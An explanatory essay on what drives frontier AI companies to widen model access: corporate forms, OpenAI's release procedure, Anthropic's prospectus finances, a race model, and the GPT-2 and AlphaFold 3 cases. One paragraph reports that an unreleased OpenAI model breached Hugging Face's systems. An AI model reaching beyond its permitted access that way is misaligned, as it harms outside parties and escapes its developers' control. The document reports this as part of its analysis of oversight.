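# What pushes AI companies to widen access to their models, and whether governance can restrain it

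## Levels of access, corporate forms and who decides on a release

A few companies build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Each decides largely for itself who may use its models, for what, and at what price. Wider use brings in money and helps a company keep up with its rivals, and many employees also believe it does good. These companies have promised to hold back models that are too dangerous to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted unusual legal structures, which they hope will help them keep those promises when investors would prefer that they didn't.

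Whether the structures work is an open question. Answering it means examining who decided what for particular models, which takes some knowledge of how companies release models and who has the power to stop a release.

### Levels of access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, when staff train and test it in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for their work; and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. External deployment ranges from a tool for a few vetted customers to a file that anyone can download, so it helps to distinguish four levels of access.

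| Level | Who can use the model | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | It can switch the model off |
| Restricted access | Vetted customers or partners | It can end any customer's access |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, subject to refusals, monitoring and bans | It can add restrictions or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Nothing, for copies that people have already downloaded |

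The most important distinction is between the last row and the rows above it. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. While they stay on the company's servers, users send requests and get answers, and the company can cut off access. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy, run and retrain the model, for instance so that it stops refusing requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, lists publishing weights among the changes that can require a new safety review, along with letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data).

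Even above that line, a company can reverse a release only in part. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to selected customers of its programme for authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. OpenAI can close a customer's account, but the customer keeps any exploits already saved. OpenAI also reported attempts to "distill" its models, which means training another model on their answers, and it could not withdraw a successful copy either. The restriction was also partly temporary. OpenAI planned to extend the model to every approved customer of the programme within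 weeks, and on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them.

Internal use also carries risks. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model with no outside users breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

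A company can also widen access without announcing a release. A price cut lets in people who could not afford the model before, and it makes thousands of attempts cheaper for someone with bad intentions. Loosening refusals allows uses the company previously blocked. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become much more cautious over time. She said competition, including from open Chinese models, may tempt the companies to rethink some of those guardrails.

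Changes like these are easy to miss. OpenAI's framework covers any significant change in deployment conditions that makes existing safety reports out of date, and it lists rate limits (caps on how much a customer can use) as a possible safeguard. Its examples of changes that need review do not include price cuts.

### Corporate forms and directors' duties

In an ordinary corporation, the directors owe their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully, to the corporation and its stockholders. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the traditional reading of this duty as an obligation to maximise stockholder value. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's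 view refusing would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

That example concerns a sale, where the conflict is sharpest. An ordinary board has much more room to delay a product, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on adequate information, and because a disastrous release would cost stockholders money too. Stockholders who disagree can sue, but they can more easily replace the directors. In a young company, the stockholders with this power are usually venture capital firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that such investors typically insist on board seats and on preferred shares with special rights, and that investors who control the board can hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and steer long-term strategy.

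OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company, under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one public benefit in its founding certificate. The board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

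The board does not have to put safety or anything else first, because the statute contains no ranking. A director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. One board could release a risky model because the revenue would pay for research, another could withhold the same model to protect the public, and both would probably comply. The corporate form mostly protects directors who want to be cautious and does little to compel caution from those who do not.

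Enforcement is also limited. The public benefit does not create a duty from directors to its intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public cannot sue the board for neglecting it, though someone injured by a product may have other claims. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%.

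For companies of this size, a stock market listing greatly reduces the stake investors need to sue. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, put OpenAI's valuation in early 2026 at over $500 billion, so plaintiffs would have needed more than $10 billion of its stock to reach two per cent. Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026, and the Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, but after a listing, investors with $2 million of stock could sue. These investors may object to too much caution as readily as to too little.

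A PBC must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. A company can abandon the status. xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law in April 2023 and stopped being one in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

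Founders who want a firmer constraint can give control of the company to someone other than its ordinary stockholders. One option is a nonprofit, as at OpenAI, where a foundation appoints the operating company's board. A nonprofit's directors must pursue its charitable purpose and may not take a share of its earnings. The state attorney general enforces these duties. Members of the public generally cannot sue, but they can petition the attorney general, as critics of OpenAI's restructuring did in 2025.

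A purpose trust holds votes to serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a single share that carries the power to elect directors but no claim on profits. Since such a trust has no ordinary beneficiary with a reason to sue, enforcement depends on whoever its terms or a court appoint. In practice, the trustees have power over who sits on the board but do not run the company.

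Founder control works through special shares with extra votes. A founder with a voting majority controls whether directors are removed, and so can ignore impatient investors, whether to hold a model back or to release it faster. Founder control adds no duty to the public. Other stockholders can still sue over a breach of duty, but they cannot outvote the founder. A company may combine several of these forms. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation with a trust, and its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters.

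### The path of a release decision

Companies use safety frameworks to decide when a model is too dangerous, since none of these forms settles that. The frameworks are published policies that tie safeguards, or a pause, to what a model can do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, counts twelve companies with such a policy, including all five named above. The policies share elements such as thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, security against theft of the weights, and limits on deployment.

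OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route is rated "High", and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model that opens a new kind of route is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

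OpenAI starts with testing. It runs automated tests, with indicative scores set in advance, and can add slower work such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and they treat the result as a lower bound. Astra, an OpenAI model, went through several rounds of testing in 2026. OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

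Commercial staff can put pressure on a release decision through the launch date, which limits the time for tests. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI's new framework followed reports that safety reviews had become much shorter than at the time of GPT-4, its 2023 model. OpenAI said it relied on automated tests because it now released better models more often and needed methods that could keep pace.

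The test results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, with a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

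OpenAI's procedure also allows a rival's release to change what the group asks for. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

The chief executive or the designated deputy makes the final decision on a release and accepts the remaining risk. Pressure from investors matters most at this point, because in a typical start-up they can replace the person who decides. OpenAI's investors do not choose its board, so they have to exert pressure through the terms of their funding. Ebrahim describes a funding round in late 2024 that would have turned into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional for-profit form.

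The board's Safety and Security Committee comes last. OpenAI has said that company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that it can demand reports and review decisions. Under the framework, the full board may reverse a decision, and Ebrahim notes that the restructuring terms of October 2025 give the committee authority that could extend to halting a release. But the framework does not require the committee's consent in advance, so a release goes ahead unless someone intervenes. For open weights, a reversal after publication would come too late.

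Outsiders can press a company at any stage, though they have to argue over a text that the company wrote and interprets. Fortune (2026) reported such a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Safety experts said that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. The framework's wording better supports the critics, because its table mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk but attaches no such condition to the safeguard. OpenAI's reading is still possible, and the framework gives no outside party the power to settle the disagreement.

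OpenAI can also change the text. The 2025 version called for a halt to further development of any Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to revise the document before it had such a model. According to Axios, it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it classified Astra as Critical. The Astra announcement set out its own safeguards. OpenAI was therefore working out the rules for its most dangerous category when it already had a particular model to consider.

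Law has begun to narrow this freedom. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet a Californian statute and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does. In a policy paper, OpenAI conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for such risks and called for public standards and independent verification.

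Because so many people can influence a release decision, it is hard to tell from the outcome alone what caused it. OpenAI says that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The board committee may have insisted on this, or the chief executive may have decided unprompted. Fear of lawsuits could also have been enough, and it would influence an ordinary corporation just as much. A legal structure or a particular leader deserves credit or blame only if the decision would have been different without it, so the question in each case is what the company would otherwise have released or held back.

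## How revenue, investment and competition push towards wider access

Knowing how much money was at stake helps us judge what a company would have released without its special structure. Most frontier developers keep those sums private, but Anthropic (2026) had to disclose many of them in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus is the clearest account so far of what a frontier developer gains from wider use of its models and what it would lose by waiting.

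### Revenue from new models

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion, which leaves about $4.73 billion for the first quarter and implies growth of roughly 145% between the two. Revenue rose another 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry in his newsletter thezvi, attributed the slower growth mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's.

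Most of Anthropic's customers pay by the amount of text and code its models process, so the company earns more when existing customers find new uses for them. By September 2026, customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. With this pricing, loosening a restriction can raise revenue without bringing in new customers. For example, if Anthropic lets a model work for hours without supervision, it can charge for hours of work.

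Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

Serving more people has also become very profitable. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. A company with a margin that wide can cut prices and still make money on the extra use. In September Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. It attributed the savings to lower prices and greater efficiency,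 and said it had preserved its margins.

Even free users help Anthropic commercially, because some try Claude at home and then ask for it at work. Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", a phrase highlighted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free access at no more than $640 million for the half-year, about 4% of revenue.

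A shortage of chips has so far limited how widely Anthropic could offer its models. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power. This makes its past restrictions harder to interpret, because a company short of chips has a reason to restrict a model that takes a lot of computing power to run, even if it has no safety concerns about it. As Anthropic gains capacity, its incentive to widen access will grow.

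Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest backers, gain from wider use of Claude because they own shares in the company, rent computing power to it and resell Claude through their cloud platforms, which accounted for 47% of its revenue in 2025. They also compete with it, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the company's warning that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to chips. If Anthropic holds a model back, a reseller that competes with it can offer its own model to the same customers instead.

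### Compute commitments and the cost of a delay

Anthropic has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power over the next decade. Reported totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. Some of the figures below come from two of the reports already mentioned. The rest come from 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report that relays Reuters; Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft; and *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, a tally by New York Times reporters Muppidi and Hirsch.

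| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $415 billion | The 80% of the $518 billion below that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if it leaves capacity unused | Calculated from 24 Chasa |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel | thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal |
| At least $518 billion | Cloud services and computing capacity over ten years | 24 Chasa |
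| Over $600 billion | All cloud and computing commitments in the draft, leaving out a possible $150 billion still under negotiation | Asianet Newsable |
| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers | Kahawatungu |
| Up to $807 billion | All the contracts in the filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel and some that depend on delivery | Muppidi and Hirsch |

The lowest figure is the most useful for assessing delay, because Anthropic owes that money no matter how few people use its models. The highest is closer to what the company expects to need if it keeps growing.

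Anthropic has planned for much more revenue than it has now. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion. That would have to grow by more than half to cover those five deals alone.

By a rough calculation, a three-month delay might have cost Anthropic $13.4 billion. This assumes that four-fifths of the third quarter's $16.8 billion came from models less than six months old, and that Anthropic would have lost all of that income.

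That is an upper bound on the quarter's lost sales, because customers such as firms that use Claude to write software would have kept buying the older models. If revenue had stayed at its second-quarter level, which is a more realistic assumption, Anthropic would have lost the $5.2 billion of growth. It keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so the loss after those costs would have been around $3.5 billion. Even this is probably too high, since it attributes all of the quarter's growth to new models.

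The damage could outlast the quarter if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers have no long-term contract, and that five of them supply about 25% of revenue. But the third quarter is some evidence against a sudden collapse, because revenue rose by 45% even though, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models were behind for much of it.

Meanwhile, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that its agreements with SpaceXAI, the company that includes Musk's xAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Three months at that rate would cost about $9.3 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can leave one SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion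 agreement with Amazon runs until 2036. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements.

One quarter's delay would not cause that. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, roughly ten times the upper bound above. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit of almost $1 billion. Anthropic can therefore afford to wait, and it sometimes has. The Indian Express reports that, according to the prospectus, the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

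### What a delay costs the people who decide

A delay that Anthropic can easily afford may still be expensive for its shareholders, who include many of the people involved in the decision. The value of their shares depends on what investors expect the company to earn years from now, and those expectations change quickly. 24 Chasa reported that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, compared with a figure of around $2 trillion a week earlier. The difference is 37 times the most that a three-month delay could have cost in sales.

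If investors took a delayed model as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind, and the share price fell by 10%, shareholders would lose $150 billion at the lower valuation. If investors thought instead that Anthropic had avoided a disaster, the price might not fall at all. Managers cannot know in advance how investors will react, and just before a listing they have an unusually strong reason not to risk a delay.

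AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, which gives staff a large financial stake in the company's value. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, each 1% of the company owned by staff would be worth $15 billion, or an average of $2.8 million per employee. An engineer who reports a problem with a model may therefore put colleagues' money at risk as well as their own. Staff can also put pressure on a board by threatening to leave. At OpenAI in 2023, a planned sale of employees' shares gave staff a financial reason to want their chief executive back.

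Employee ownership can encourage caution too. Someone who expects to hold shares for ten years should want to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin the company. But even a patient shareholder has too little reason to be careful, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, while the people harmed by a dangerous model could lose far more. Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which weakens their personal motive to raise the share price but does not remove the incentive, because a higher price also means more money for the charities.

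Anthropic's share classes keep investors from outvoting its founders, but the founders still stand to lose money if their shares fall in value. This is the practical argument for giving some power over the company to people without a financial stake.

### A model of the race

Besides losing money through delay, many people in the industry worry about who will get to powerful AI first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mathematically modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

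Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins everything. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an *e* of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

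Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore accept defeat if

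*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. (This assumes that the leader wins ties. Some less safe pairs of choices are also stable, in the sense that neither team would gain by changing its own choice alone, but both teams do better in this one.)

| Leader's advantage, *d* | Enmity, *e* | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
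|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

The numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for real companies. With these numbers, a close race is dangerous even when the teams only moderately dislike each other's success. Good intentions may not help, because founders who are convinced that only their own company can be trusted with powerful AI have a high *e*, which makes them take more risks in this model.

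Suppose the leader's board sets a minimum safety level of 0.6, and the rival knows the board will keep to it. With an advantage of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the rule changes nothing, because the leader was going to choose 0.8 anyway. The rule helps only if managers panic and reduce safety more than they need to.

Without the board's rule, the leader, with an advantage of 0.1, would have chosen a safety level of 0.2. The rule makes it much slower, so the rival can win with any safety level below 0.5. The rival will do so, because winning at just under that level is worth almost 0.5 to it, while a win by the leader is worth only 0.3. The leader therefore loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to just over 50% because the rival no longer has to hurry so much.

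A weaker rule can make things worse. If the board sets the minimum at 0.25, the rival has to go below 0.15 to win, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to slightly over 85%. In a close race, a small unilateral sacrifice gives victory to a rival who takes more risk than the leader would have.

The outcome improves most when the same minimum applies to both companies. If neither may go below 0.6, the leader can choose 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster drops to 30%. This is the logic behind Anthropic's position that companies should slow down together. It also explains why a company might sincerely want a common rule but refuse to follow it alone.

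Most of the differences between real competition and the model make it easier for companies to be cautious. The model has only one prize, so a team that falls behind at the wrong moment loses for good. In contrast, Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter of 2026 and then released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best AI model available. Companies that expect many more rounds can risk losing one. They might be less willing to do so if they believed the next round would be the last, and some of their leaders talk as if it could be.

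The model also has no regulator to impose a common minimum safety standard and no customers who might prefer the safer product, so safety is only a disadvantage to a team. A losing team's AI does no harm in the model. In reality, several companies have dangerous AI systems at once, so a board that slows its own company reduces one source of risk even if a rival takes the lead.

### Whether safety sells

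Anthropic's leaders argue that customers prefer reliable and secure AI. The company told prospective investors that building it is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". If they are right, the race is less dangerous than the race model implies, because a company could gain a competitive advantage by being careful.

There are good reasons to expect the market to reward caution to some extent. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* notes that businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and a bank that lets an AI agent work in its systems will pay more for one that won't leak or delete its records. Anthropic's revenue has also grown fourteenfold in a year despite its reputation as the cautious company.

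That growth is weak evidence because customers may have chosen Anthropic for reasons other than safety. Daily Sabah attributes the growth to Anthropic's early focus on training its models to write code. Growth also slowed in the third quarter when customers were unhappy with how well the models worked, which suggests that performance affects sales. A proper test would compare sales of two equally capable models with different safety records, but Anthropic's accounts do not allow that comparison.

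Anthropic was less confident elsewhere in the prospectus. Wang and Soni report that it called the returns on its safety spending unclear and the work "resource-intensive", and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure leaves out staff time and is a poor measure of quality, but it does not suggest that Anthropic expects safety to be its main selling point.

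Prospectuses are also hard to use as evidence of what managers believe. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. They do so partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. An admission that safety might not be profitable could therefore be a legal precaution, and the claim that it will be profitable could be meant to attract investors.

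The bigger difficulty is that customers pay for protection from harm to themselves, while the harms that safety frameworks address fall mainly on people who aren't customers. The bank cares whether the model leaks its records, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger design a biological weapon. It may be annoyed when safeguards against that refuse a legitimate request.

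Each AI company has a reason to spend less on safety than would be best for all of them together, because some of the benefit goes to its competitors. The Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. A company that prevents such an incident protects its rivals without being paid for it, and remains exposed to their mistakes.

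Even when safety attracts customers, it may lead to wider access, because a hospital or government department that trusts a model will use it for more sensitive work. The market then rewards companies for making their released models dependable, but much less for withholding a profitable model, which is the decision that the promises in safety frameworks are meant to govern.

### The value of a model that nobody outside can use

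A company can benefit from a new model without releasing it, by using it to build the next one. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

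METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that number very uncertain as well. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and still directed the work themselves. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

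The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could increase the pace again. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

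If the central estimates are roughly right, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, so three months of work produces what used to take six. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Without that share, the pace would fall to about 1.2 times the old one, and three months of work would produce what used to take 3.6. A three-month ban on using AI for research would therefore set Anthropic back by about ten weeks of progress at the old pace. Delaying a model's public release by three months while continuing to use it internally would reduce Anthropic's revenue but would not necessarily slow its research. The delay could even speed up research by freeing chips, because Anthropic uses the same pool for customers and research.

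This makes restricted access easier for a company to accept than the revenue figures alone would suggest, and a weaker sign of caution. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR described came from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's researchers could use these models, but customers could not.

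Rivals cannot see such models either, so they have to guess how far behind they are, and published information may not help them much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and found that the risk report understated the acceleration in AI development. A rival that suspects a hidden lead has a reason to hurry, even when nobody is releasing anything.

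## Science and public benefit as reasons to widen access

Some of the pressure to release models comes from people who would not profit from it. Scientists want better tools, and many employees of AI companies believe that withholding a useful model does harm. Even a board without investors would have to answer their arguments.

### Three arguments for wider access

The best-known argument is that withholding a capable model delays discoveries and cures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI could soon bring "profound progress" against ancient diseases, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If he is right, waiting means more people die. Suppose a model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and delaying the model delays the treatment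 by the same amount. Holding the model back for three months would then result in 25,000 more deaths.

The same arithmetic can support waiting. If an immediate release added a one in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 25 million people, the expected loss would also be 25,000 lives.

The strongest reply is that patients can benefit from a treatment even if only researchers have access to the model. If vetted laboratories would do nine-tenths of the useful work, a company could give them the model immediately and make everyone else wait, which would reduce the deaths caused by the delay to about 2,500. Vetting does favour well-known institutions over talented outsiders. Lack of access to a model is also rarely the only thing holding up a cure. The developers of Evo 2, a model that designs DNA, still find it slow and expensive to build long DNA molecules and test them in living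 cells, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*.

OpenAI has long made a different argument, that developers find out how people use and misuse a model only by releasing it. Under its approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", it releases something limited, watches what happens, and applies the lessons to the next release. This works well for harms that are common, visible and small enough to correct, such as spam, but badly for rare catastrophes. If one user in ten million would attempt a mass killing, a trial release to 100,000 people has a 99% chance of including no such user. The company would then learn nothing about the danger that worried it most, and could mistake the absence of attacks for evidence that the model is safe.

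The third argument is that closed models concentrate power in the few companies that own them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers, describes one benefit of openness, which is that other people can adapt a published multilingual model to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

Concern about developers' power is a good argument for open weights, which Meta has published for several models, but a poor one for most other ways of widening access. When a company lets more customers use a closed model, it can still raise the price or cut them off, and it may gain power as more people come to depend on it. Publishing the weights removes that control, but it also leaves the developer unable to cut off attackers. The strongest reply is therefore to keep the model restricted but share the decision about who gets access.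 Stanford researchers proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would shut them out next time.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried an early form of iterative deployment with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It had built four versions and at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It followed with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written by OpenAI staff and outside partners, attributes the delay to fears that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

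OpenAI used the nine months to study the model's risks. It gave four research organisations early access, and its staff monitored forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. The staff found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly soon after the announcement and from people who did not understand the technology well. Researchers at Cornell found that making the model larger brought diminishing returns in fooling human readers. OpenAI concluded there was "minimal evidence of misuse" and released the full model.

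That conclusion covered only the people OpenAI could observe. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not easily monitor the most capable attackers, such as government-backed groups, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The delay also protected the public only until someone else built the same model. Students in Munich and at Brown University separately reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and the Brown group published its version.

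A staged release can also fail by accident. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Commercial and scientific motives both favoured releasing GPT-2, although neither was strong. OpenAI gave the model away, and other developers quickly built writing aids and programming tools with it. OpenAI lost little by being cautious, so the case provides almost no evidence of how the company would behave with billions of dollars at stake. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the case doesn't show whether a staged release would have caught a harmful model.

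### AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2

Google DeepMind had more to lose from openness when it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts the shapes that proteins take together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up many drugs. Researchers had been able to download and modify the previous version, but DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial use.

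GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that structural biologists were furious and that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, who helped write the letter, recalled colleagues asking how DeepMind could make claims that nobody else could test. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the scientists' complaint that they also could not use the software on a large scale.

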